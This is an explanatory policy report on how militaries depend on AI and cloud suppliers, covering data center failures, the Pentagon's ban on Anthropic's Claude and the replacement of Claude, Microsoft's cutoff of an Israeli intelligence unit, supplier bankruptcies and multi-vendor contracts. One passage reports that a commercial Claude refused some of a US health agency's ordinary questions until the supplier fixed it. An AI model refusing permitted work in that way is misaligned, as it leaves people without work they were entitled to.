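Most commands don't need to keep all their work running when a data center fails. If 1,000 accelerators can handle the most urgent work, a distant site of that size adds only $14 million a year to the cost. Commanders would have to decide before the failure which work to drop, and the site would have to be running already.

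Relying on whatever rented machines are available is riskier. After the March strikes, Amazon urged all its customers in the affected regions to move elsewhere, so they were looking for space at the same time. Justin Copie, whose company is an Amazon partner, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce AI computing is. Even fewer data centers can take secret work.

### Mobile data centers

Armed forces can also bring computing with them. In June 2026, Amazon and the defense company Anduril announced a venture to build mobile data centers for the front lines, and Amazon named Anduril its preferred national security provider (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril and Amazon’s mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing*). The venture aims to provide edge computing, which means processing data close to where sensors collect it. Google also sells small modular data centers for use near battlefields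 or bases, according to The Intercept.

The Pentagon plans modular units of up to 1 megawatt each. At Abilene's ratio of computing to power, a 1-megawatt unit could run about 1,200 Nvidia H100-class accelerators. One such unit could replace the 1,000 accelerators the example command uses in peacetime, but replacing those it uses in wartime would take seven units.

A mobile data center can work without a network, and moving it makes it harder to find. But far from a working grid, it needs regular fuel deliveries, since a 1-megawatt diesel generator burns roughly 1,700 gallons a day at full power. Its heat can also reveal its position.

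Mobile units protect better against losing a building than against losing a supplier. A unit that runs Amazon's software may keep working for a while if Amazon withdraws, but it will eventually need updates, spare parts and perhaps a renewed license.

### Why a large AI job is harder to move than a database

A database runs on ordinary servers, which every large cloud region has. Its operator can keep a second copy elsewhere, update it continuously and redirect users to it when the first copy fails. Moving a database takes planning, but finding suitable machines is rarely the hardest part.

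A large training run needs thousands of accelerators free at the same time and connected by a very fast network. The saved progress is easy to move. For a model with a trillion weights, it might be about 16 terabytes, which a dedicated 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry in just over 20 minutes. Training data can take much longer. Ten petabytes of video and sensor recordings would take more than nine days on the same link, so the developer should store a copy at a second site in advance.

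A developer that loses a data center during a training run has to find accelerators elsewhere. Another site might have only 3,000 free for a run that used 9,000. If the model fits on them at all, training will take about three times as long. Developers can spread one run over several sites, but the accelerators have to keep exchanging results, often every few seconds. Over long distances, this takes special software and very fast links, which are hard to set up during an emergency.

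The chips may also be different. Software tuned for Amazon's Trainium chips won't run unchanged on Nvidia's, and engineers may need weeks to convert and test it.

Answering analysts' questions is easier to move to another data center than training because each question can be handled separately. A command can install the model at several sites beforehand and send each question to a site that is working. If the command loses half its accelerators, it can limit who uses the system or switch to a smaller model. After losing a site, it should pause any training and use the remaining machines to answer analysts' questions.

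## When a supplier refuses, is banned or goes under

A military can lose a computing service while every machine in the data center is still working. In 2025 Microsoft stopped providing part of the cloud service used by an Israeli intelligence unit. In 2026 the Pentagon lost Anthropic's Claude because the US government banned the supplier. No military is publicly known to have lost AI computing because a data center owner went bankrupt, but one failed cloud company gave its civilian customers about two weeks to leave.

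### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The military used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's terms allowed these customers to use the models for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

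In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum then required similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the Pentagon mainly technical reasons. He said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic said that giving up these limits would betray its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

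The Pentagon held that the government decides which lawful operations to carry out and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

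A commander has reason to worry that a tool's terms of use could cause an argument during an operation. But the two limits had been in Anthropic's terms from the start, and the Pentagon identified no operation that the company had tried to stop.

### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Hegseth said he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that the military needed Claude, which the first treated as too dangerous to use.

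Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

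Michael was still negotiating. On March 4 he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

Some civilian agencies cut off Claude much faster. The federal personnel office blocked access immediately. On March 2, three days after the president's order, the health department was still telling employees to find out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. An agency that already kept a list of these dependencies would know what a ban would disrupt.

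### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. One law, Section 3252 of Title 10, covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco heard the lawsuit over that designation. She suspended the designation and the wider ban on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27.

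Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found no evidence that the company was likely to commit sabotage. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin noted that federal agencies were meanwhile discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cyber defense.

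The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to designations under it go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On April 8 the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a litigation database. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, explained that after the ruling contractors could use Claude for other customers but not in their Pentagon work.

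The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law covers the risk of anyone, whatever their motives, manipulating a product so that it stops working as intended. Anthropic argued that it had no remote off switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

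Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate and deceptive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being labeled a national security threat.

Her warning matters for other suppliers because, under the majority's reading, almost any company that updates its own software and limits how customers use it could qualify as a risk. The majority's point about updates is also sound, because a customer that needs new versions has to trust whoever makes them.

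Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On November 20, with the request still pending, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. Until the court acts, the second designation keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems despite Lin's ruling on the first.

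The lawsuits matter a great deal to Anthropic's business, but winning both would not have kept Claude running on those systems. Lin's injunction expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers by lawful means, so a military office that relied on Claude needed a replacement whoever won.

### How long it took to replace Claude

By September 10 most of the classified work had moved to other models, and Michael said the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reports him saying that work on the Maven targeting platform had moved "months ago". If the Pentagon met that target, the replacement took about seven months from the president's order, about a month longer than the 180-day deadline allowed. In early October, a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) said that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's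 tools.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the switch had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Both men had an interest in calling the change a success, since Michael had pushed for it and Palantir sells Maven. The Pentagon has not published tests comparing the models on military work.

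Michael told a conference in Washington that the switch took so long because the Pentagon was "single-threaded on one vendor" and because connecting a model to a classified system takes much more work than running one on a public cloud (Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*). Cloud providers and the Pentagon also have to test each new model before anyone can use it in operations. The Pentagon has since signed agreements with eight companies.

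Only the model layer failed, while the data centers that ran Claude, the networks, the user accounts and Maven itself kept working. Engineers only had to connect another model, adjust the software that sent it questions and get the result approved. That helps explain why the job took seven months, while the Navy's ship-systems command expected to need at least 36 months to leave Microsoft's cloud.

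The phase-out also kept the military from suddenly losing a tool it depended on. The war with Iran began the day after the president's order, and the military reportedly kept using Claude in it. Judging by Michael's account, Maven's users would have had no approved substitute if Claude had become unavailable that day.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In the Israeli case, the cloud provider itself made the decision. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Much of the data was in a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands.

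Microsoft ordered an outside review. On September 25, 50 days after the story appeared, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the story, and that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians anywhere.

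Microsoft said it had not looked at the unit's data, out of respect for customer privacy. It relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages. A provider can therefore decide that a customer has broken its rules without decrypting anything, so encryption gives a military little protection against losing service this way.

Microsoft's cutoff was selective, and the company continued to supply other parts of the Israeli military and to do cybersecurity work for the country. An anonymous Israeli official said the decision did not damage the military's capabilities. That may be true, but officials rarely admit such damage.

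The *Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first story. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed this, so the data's final destination is not publicly known.

A dedicated link of 100 gigabits per second could transfer 8,000 terabytes of recordings in a little over seven days, but rebuilding the software that searches and analyzes them could take much longer.

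People who consider the surveillance unlawful can reasonably see the cutoff as late and too narrow. The case shows military planners that a provider may cut off an intelligence agency after a newspaper investigation, even if the agency's government approves of the work. The unit had several weeks to leave Microsoft's services only because journalists published before Microsoft acted.

### When the owner runs out of money

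Developers often borrow most of the cost of a data center and repay the loan from the rent. If the owner misses payments, lenders can usually demand the whole debt, collect the rent themselves or ask a court to appoint a receiver to run the property on their behalf. A receiver normally wants to keep the site running, because a data center full of paying tenants is worth more than an empty one.

The danger to a tenant depends on what kind of contract it has. Under US law, the main possibilities are:

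- **The lender forecloses.** In many states, this can end a lease that the tenant signed after the owner took out the mortgage. Tenants can protect themselves with a non-disturbance agreement, in which the lender promises to honor the lease.
- **The owner files for bankruptcy and abandons a building lease.** The tenant can generally stay until the lease ends, but the owner no longer has to provide power, cooling or repairs. The tenant can only deduct the value of the lost services from its rent.
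- **A cloud provider files for bankruptcy and abandons a service contract.** The customer has no right to stay on the machines. It can claim damages, but it joins the other unsecured creditors, who may recover only part of what they are owed.
- **The court approves a sale.** The buyer may be able to take the property free of earlier claims. Some appeals courts have allowed such a sale to end even a tenant's right to stay, so the tenant has to watch the case and object in time.

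The Pentagon would normally have to approve the buyer as its new contractor, because a supplier can't transfer a federal contract to another company on its own. If the Pentagon refused, it would have to leave the data center or find another way to keep the machines.

Many bankruptcies do little harm to tenants. Cyxtera, which ran data centers in several countries, filed for bankruptcy in June 2023 with more debt than it could carry. It kept operating, and the investment firm Brookfield agreed to buy it for $775 million.

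Other provider failures have been much worse for customers. In September 2013 the American cloud storage company Nirvanix gave customers about two weeks to remove their data, although some got a short extension. When the British computing company 2e2 failed earlier that year, its administrators asked data center customers for between £4,000 and £40,000 each to keep the site running. They warned that returning everyone's data could take up to 16 weeks.

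A military tenant can't prevent this by paying its own rent on time. In the earlier example, defense reserves 1,000 of a site's 10,000 accelerators and one AI laboratory uses the other 9,000. At $3 an hour for each accelerator, the laboratory pays about $237 million a year and the military about $26 million. Suppose the owner needs $200 million a year for loan payments and running costs. If the laboratory leaves and the owner can't find another tenant, the military's rent covers only 13% of that. The military would have to pay almost eight times its current rent to keep the site open on its own.

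The military should check the finances of the site's largest commercial tenant as well as the owner's. Long leases help only if that tenant can pay and has no early way out, such as the 90-day exit clause in Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX.

A military may also depend on several companies for its access to a data center. If the owner of the Abilene buildings defaulted, for example, Oracle could defend its lease in court, but a customer of OpenAI would have no lease and would have to rely on Oracle and OpenAI to keep the service running.

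### When the owner changes

A financially healthy owner can still sell to someone the military doesn't trust. The Australian Department of Defence kept sensitive data in a Sydney data center owned by Global Switch, a British company. Chinese investors bought 49% of Global Switch in December 2016. In 2017, the Australian government announced that the department would move its data out, although the center was still working normally. The move was expected to cost about A$200 million. The department needed more time and later extended its lease to 2025.

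The department's servers were in its own secured space, and there is no public evidence that the new investors gained access to them. But a building's owner chooses the staff and contractors who work there, and can learn a lot from a tenant's deliveries and power use.

The US government can block some foreign purchases on national security grounds, and companies with facility clearances have to report changes in foreign ownership. Those rules are much less useful against a domestic buyer that wants to end defense work or raise the rent. A military can ask for a contract clause that lets it approve a new owner, or leave without penalty and with help moving. The clause should also cover a sale of the parent company, because a buyer can take over a company without changing its contracts.

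### Would more notice have helped?

A notice period protects a mission only if it lasts at least as long as the move to a replacement:

**gap in service = time to replace − notice period**

If the answer is negative, there is time to spare. The table uses the seven months it took to replace Claude and the Navy command's estimate for leaving Microsoft's cloud:

| Service lost | Notice | Time to replace | Gap |
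|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with the 180-day phase-out | 6 months | 7 months | 1 month |
| Claude, with 90 days' notice | 3 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| Navy platform on Microsoft's cloud, with 180 days' notice | 6 months | 36 months | 30 months |

The Pentagon could avoid the one-month gap for Claude because it controlled the deadline and the copies of the model. It might also have moved faster if it had had less time. Maven, probably its most urgent case, was finished months before the rest.

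If Microsoft had been required to give six months' notice, Unit 8200 would have kept its services until about March 2026. But cloud contracts usually let the provider suspend a customer immediately for breaking its rules, whatever notice it must give in other cases. A military could ask for the notice period to cover alleged violations too. Few providers would agree to keep processing data they believed a customer was using illegally, but they might agree to let the customer download it.

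A notice period offers the least protection in a bankruptcy, because a company that can't pay its electricity bill can't keep the machines on for six months, even if it promised to. The tenant can reduce this risk by having the owner set aside enough money for several months of operation in an account that other creditors can't reach.

### Help with moving

A long-standing federal contract clause can require a supplier to help with a handover for up to 90 days after a contract ends. Another lets the government extend many service contracts by up to six months. Neither period would have been long enough if the Pentagon had needed Claude's supplier until every system had moved to a replacement.

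More help from Anthropic would probably have saved little time. Amodei had offered to help, and Hegseth's announcement required the company to keep supplying the Pentagon during the transition. The slow work was connecting and approving other companies' models, which Anthropic could not do.

Help from the old supplier matters much more for a cloud platform, because the supplier knows how it stores the data, handles the encryption keys and connects its own tools. The contract should require the supplier to document all this while relations are good, and to let the military practice moving a small system every year. A practice move would also give the military a measured replacement time to use in the formula.

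Unit 8200 seems to have copied its data without needing much cooperation from Microsoft, but after 2e2 failed, its customers needed help and had to pay for it. If a supplier becomes insolvent, a recent copy of the data stored elsewhere is more useful to the customer than a promise of help.

### Copies the supplier cannot switch off

If Anthropic had stopped supplying the Pentagon, the copies of Claude already deployed there could have kept working, provided that the cloud company kept its machines on. According to the Northern District of California's order, Anthropic or its partners supplied a finished model, and Anthropic could neither see the Pentagon's questions nor change the copy afterward. It enforced its limits on use only through the contract.

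OpenAI runs the safety filters around its own model, which gives it a form of control that Anthropic did not have. The Pentagon may therefore have switched to a supplier that can interrupt its model, which Anthropic could not do, even though OpenAI accepted the "all lawful uses" language that Anthropic had rejected.

A copy also keeps the behavior it learned in training. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude that refused to answer some of its questions. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. A customer whose copy was no longer supported would have to retrain the model without the supplier's help, if the license and available tools allowed it, or accept the refusals.

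A customer's copy of a model needs a license that survives a dispute, for example a right to keep using it for 12 months after either side ends the contract. Under US bankruptcy law, if a bankrupt developer abandons a software license, the customer can usually keep using the version it has, as long as it keeps paying. It can't demand updates, so the copy gradually falls behind newer models.

Copies of the AI models on its own computers could have let Unit 8200 continue some of its analysis after Microsoft withdrew, but the unit would still have needed somewhere to store and process thousands of terabytes of data. A copy of a model is useless to a tenant of a bankrupt data center if the only machines that can run it are in that data center.

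### Taking over the service

Step-in rights let a customer, or a company it chooses, take over a service when the supplier can't or won't provide it. They work better for a data center building than for an AI model. If the owner of a data hall dedicated to military use stopped paying its staff, the Pentagon could send in another operator to run the power and cooling. That operator would need drawings, passwords, spare parts, security clearances and probably some of the existing employees.

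A US bankruptcy filing automatically stops most attempts to take control of the company's property, so a military might have to ask a judge before it could use its step-in rights. The owner's lenders often have similar rights. A military tenant should therefore agree with the lenders, before construction begins, on which of them would take over first and that the other would keep the site running.

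Step-in rights would have been of little use to Unit 8200. Its data was in a commercial region that Microsoft also ran for other customers, and an Israeli agency could hardly have taken over a data center in the Netherlands. To take over Claude, the US government would have needed the weights, the training software and staff who could resign. Hegseth instead threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply the model. A company under such an order might comply and still lose the engineers it needs to build the next version.

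None of these clauses stops a government from banning its own supplier. The Pentagon could limit that risk with an internal rule requiring offices to name and test a replacement before they remove a banned product from a critical system, unless there is evidence that the product is already doing harm. The March order gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Claude, but the time needed to replace it will vary by system.

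## Buying from several suppliers at once

Emil Michael said replacing Claude was slow partly because the Pentagon had only one AI supplier, and the Pentagon has since signed up eight. US intelligence and defense officials had already moved from one cloud computing supplier to several between 2013 and 2022. They found it much easier to add companies to a contract than to prepare a second company to take over the first one's work.

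### The CIA's cloud contracts

In 2013 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) hired Amazon to provide cloud services to the CIA and other intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency. Press reports put the value of the contract, called C2S, at up to $600 million over ten years.

The CIA awarded the successor contract, C2E, to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM in November 2020. The five companies compete for individual orders over 15 years. The CIA never disclosed a ceiling, but its earlier planning documents put the value in the "tens of billions" of dollars, according to Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020).

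Of the five companies on the CIA's cloud contract, Amazon was still the only one that could host data at every classification level, including Top Secret, according to Nextgov's *CIA Awards Secret Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Contract* (2020). An agency moving a Top Secret system therefore had only one supplier to choose from. Giannetti, an Air Force reserve intelligence officer, called the situation disturbing in 2021 and suggested a government-owned cloud run by cleared contractors.

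Microsoft opened its own Top Secret regions in August 2021, and Google announced Top Secret approval in April 2024. The CIA doesn't publish how it divides C2E orders, so outsiders can't tell how much work has moved away from Amazon.

### JEDI and the case for a single winner

In July 2018, while the CIA was preparing to add suppliers, the Pentagon asked for bids on a cloud contract that it planned to give to just one company. The contract, called the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), was worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Most of the companies the Pentagon had consulted had recommended choosing several suppliers.

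Oracle protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose decision, *Oracle America, Inc* (2018), sets out the Pentagon's reasons for wanting a single provider. An official from the Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon's in-house technology team, testified that connecting the military's many old systems to a single cloud was "a big lift already". The Pentagon didn't have enough technical experts to do this with several companies. The contracting officer added that several clouds would increase security risks, make it harder to bring data together for AI, and cost more to administer. She also expected a better price from a single winner.

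Officials also told Congress that using several suppliers would be slower, because the Pentagon would have to hold a competition for each order through its slow purchasing process, Inside Defense reported in *Pentagon justifies single-award approach to JEDI cloud*. The officials did not rule out a different approach if commercial clouds became "interoperable and seamlessly integrated", according to the same article.

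Amazon's rivals and a technology trade group replied that several suppliers would keep prices down and prevent lock-in. The Pentagon thought it could instead prevent lock-in by committing to only two years and a minimum purchase, as FedScoop reported. It also required bidders to plan for a possible switch to another provider within those two years, according to CRN's *Oracle's JEDI Cloud Contract Protest Shot Down By GAO*.

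GAO rejected Oracle's protest. The Pentagon's inspector general later found the choice of a single winner "reasonable", according to Windows Central's *Pentagon IG says Microsoft JEDI contract awarded fairly, but review not definitive*. But Amazon sued after Microsoft won the contract in October 2019, and a judge stopped the work in February 2020. The Pentagon canceled JEDI in July 2021, nearly four years after the memorandum that started the project. No military office had moved its work onto JEDI by then.

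The Pentagon had wanted a single winner partly for speed, but awarding everything to one company gives the losers a strong reason to challenge the contract in court. The shortage of experts was a better argument for choosing one company, and it applies to any office that now tries to run its work on two clouds.

### Four companies under JWCC

The Pentagon announced JEDI's replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), on the day it canceled JEDI. Awarding the contract took 17 months, according to the Department of Defense. In December 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won places on a shared contract worth up to $9 billion, with work running to June 2028 (GovCon Wire (2022)).

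The ceiling limits what the Pentagon can spend, but the Pentagon guaranteed each company only $100,000, according to Fierce Network's *Pentagon's JWCC task orders top half a billion dollars*. By September 2026 it had committed about $1 billion, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). Amazon had received 55% of that, Microsoft 28%, and Google and Oracle together 17%.

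Military offices can hold a competition among the four companies for each order or skip it. MeriTalk reported that DISA placed the first four orders without competition, two with Amazon and two with Microsoft. NAVSEA later placed much larger orders with the same two companies, also without competition. Skipping the competition avoids the delay that JEDI's planners feared, but each mission still starts out tied to one company.

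The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* protects missions against some failures within a single provider. Within 18 months of the award, each company had to offer at least three data centers at every classification level. Two of them had to be at least 400 miles apart and on separate power grids. If a provider rents its infrastructure, the owner must give the government at least 120 days' notice before ending the agreement. The contract gives less help to a military office that loses a whole provider, because it doesn't cover the work of moving the office's systems to another one.

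### The successor to JWCC

DISA's next cloud contract, JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace Core, has a ceiling of $21.6 billion over up to ten years. Bids were due on October 6, 2026. The contract covers every classification level and is open to American companies that run clouds on a global scale. Providers will have to let customers move data and applications out in standardized formats, according to *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026).

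DISA's *2025 Forecast To Industry* (2025) projected the award for between April and June 2027, when the current contract would still have about a year to run. DISA expected to ask for bids by June 2026 but didn't do so until September, so the award may also come later than planned.

A companion contract, Premier, will be open to smaller cloud companies, software suppliers and startups. Washington Technology reports that DISA plans to ask for bids in early 2027 and choose winners that summer. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told a Senate subcommittee in March that the new marketplace would add providers and tools for managing several clouds together (MeriTalk). Shared tools could make switching providers easier, but if they failed, every mission that relies on them would be exposed, as the Air Force's Cloud One users were.

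### Eight AI companies and a promise

On May 1, 2026, the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle to deploy AI on its classified networks. The agreements cover impact level 6 and impact level 7, a semi-official name for the department's most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). The department promised a design that "prevents AI vendor lock".

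Michael made the promise more bluntly at a conference in Washington, saying "never again we'll be single-threaded with any one model," according to Defense One. Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive, said the Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic with four model providers. He expected different models to suit different jobs, such as writing code, managing supplies and choosing targets. Oracle stands to gain because it can rent out computing for all the models.

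The eight companies are not substitutes for one another. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply leading models. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google rent out cloud computing, and Nvidia sells most of the chips. Some of the cloud and chip companies also develop models, but a military office that lost access to Oracle's computers could not replace them with SpaceX's Grok model. Some of the eight also depend on each other. OpenAI sells to defense agencies through Amazon's cloud, so if those agencies lost access to Amazon, they could also lose OpenAI's models until OpenAI found another way to supply them.

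In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, an AI startup that had not yet publicly released a model. She also requested the full terms of all eight agreements, which the Pentagon had not published, and asked what tests it runs to compare the accuracy of different companies' models on the same task. Without such tests, the Pentagon can't know which of its new suppliers could replace one another.

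### What the June 2026 memorandum requires

President Trump turned the promise into a general policy on June 5 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He blamed previous administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", although the Pentagon signed its agreement with Anthropic during his own term. The memorandum gives defense and intelligence agencies three instructions that affect their choice of suppliers:

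- Within 120 days, or by October 3, they had to update their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors".
- They must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that missions depend on. A company must also be unable to make major changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.
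- As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

The memorandum doesn't set a minimum number of suppliers or require anyone to test a replacement. Hegseth had gone a little further in November 2025, when he told defense contractors to keep at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a program, according to *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026).

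Rented computing probably cannot fully meet the second instruction. The JWCC work statement requires providers to keep "unimpeded" control of their infrastructure so that they can fix a serious security hole within eight hours of the government's notice. A company with that much control can also shut the machines down, even if its contract forbids it. The Pentagon would need its own copy of the model on its own machines to come close to what the memorandum requires.

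The third instruction could leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers. An agency that ends a contract over a company's conduct has one fewer alternative if another supplier fails, as the Pentagon does now that it has banned Anthropic. The one-year exceptions give an agency time to prepare a replacement, but only if it requests an exception before cutting the supplier off.

### Counting real suppliers

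Counting contracts exaggerates diversity when one company gets most of the work. A better measure gives more weight to the larger suppliers:

**effective number of suppliers = 1 ÷ the sum of the squared shares**

If four companies each have 25% of the spending, the sum of the squared shares is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and the effective number of suppliers (1 divided by that sum) is 4. If the shares are 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the sum is 0.49 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.525, and the effective number is 1.9. In the second case, the buyer has four contracts, but its spending is about as concentrated as if it had split the work equally between two companies. Economists use the same sum, called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to measure how concentrated a market is.

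For JWCC, the effective number of suppliers is about 2.5 if Google and Oracle split their combined 17% equally, and 2.4 if one of them has nearly all of it.

A military can have several suppliers at one layer and only one at another. Suppose it divides its work equally among four AI models. Three of them run on one company's cloud and the fourth on another's, and both clouds use Nvidia chips:

| Layer | Shares | Effective number |
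|---|---|---|
| Models | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4.0 |
| Clouds | 75%, 25% | 1.6 |
| Accelerators | 100% | 1.0 |

Losing the larger cloud would take away three of the four models at once. A flaw in Nvidia's firmware could cause all four to fail.

The effective number is also seriously limited because it measures how spending is divided among suppliers, not whether one could do another's job. NAVSEA's orders to Microsoft and Amazon are close enough in size to give an effective number of 2.0, the highest possible for two suppliers, but Amazon could not replace Microsoft there.

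The measure can also overstate dependence. A command might spend 95% of its money with one provider and 5% on a small backup elsewhere that can take over the urgent work within an hour. Its effective number is only 1.1, but it is much less dependent than NAVSEA. The number is useful for spotting concentration in a large budget, but finding out whether a particular mission depends on one provider requires working out what would stop that mission from moving to another.

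### What ties a mission to its supplier

The fees that cloud providers usually charge for moving data out are the most visible obstacle, but often one of the cheapest. At an illustrative 5 cents a gigabyte, moving the 8,000 terabytes that Unit 8200 reportedly took out of the Netherlands would cost $400,000, a small sum for an intelligence agency. In 2024 Amazon, Google and Microsoft announced that they would waive these fees for customers leaving altogether.

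Transfer fees matter more to a customer that stays with its provider but wants to keep an up-to-date copy of its data with a second one. If its system produces 100 terabytes of changes a day, sending them to the second provider would cost about $1.8 million a year at the same price. Because the customer may never use the backup, it is easy to cut from the budget.

Proprietary services are much harder to leave. Bright and colleagues cite Amazon's Bedrock and SageMaker as AI services with their own interfaces and data formats. Developers can avoid some of this problem by packaging a program in a container, which holds the program and the software files it needs and can run on any large cloud. The Pentagon was already counting on containers to help it leave the company that won the JEDI contract. But a container doesn't include the outside services that the program uses. If the program relies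 on Microsoft's system for managing encryption keys, it will start up on Amazon's cloud and then fail when it tries to get a key.

Proprietary services save developers months of work, and a team that avoids them altogether has to build the equivalents itself, using only what every cloud offers. For a payroll system that can be down for a week, the time saved may be worth the lock-in.

Software licenses can make a program more expensive to run on a rival's cloud. In a November 2024 report on six federal agencies, GAO found two where a software company had charged extra to use its products on other companies' clouds. At three agencies, vendors had required or encouraged officials to use the vendor's own cloud. One agency had to pay a contractor to regain ownership of its data when a contract ended. None of the six had complete guidance for dealing with such restrictions (GAO).

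Security approvals cover individual services, so a mission can't move to another provider until that provider's version of each service the mission uses is approved at the right level. A company can win a place on a contract before it has those approvals. JWCC required the four companies to offer Top Secret services within 180 days of the award, subject to government authorization, but Google announced its Top Secret approval about 16 months after the award.

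Staff skills are easy to overlook because they don't appear on an invoice. An engineer who has spent five years on Microsoft's cloud knows which settings are dangerous and what a failure looks like. The same engineer would work more slowly on Amazon's cloud and make more mistakes, probably during an emergency. A military also can't quickly hire people who know the other system if those people need security clearances.

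AI adds another kind of lock-in, because engineers adapt a system to the model it uses. They write instructions that suit the model, fine-tune it on military examples, and build checks for its typical errors. Another model may not follow the same instructions correctly, or may make errors the checks don't catch. Bright and colleagues note that users also get used to a model's quirks. For example, an analyst who has learned when to distrust Claude's output has to learn this again for ChatGPT.

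Open file formats such as ONNX let engineers move a model from one company's software to another's, but only if they have the weights, which developers of the leading commercial models rarely hand over. Bright and colleagues suggest a contract clause that would give the government unlimited rights to the weights of any model trained on its data. A company might well agree to that for a small vehicle-recognition model, especially if the Pentagon paid for it, but OpenAI or Google probably wouldn't for a version of their main product. With those suppliers, the military can at least keep its own examples, instructions and test questions, and use them to adapt a replacement.

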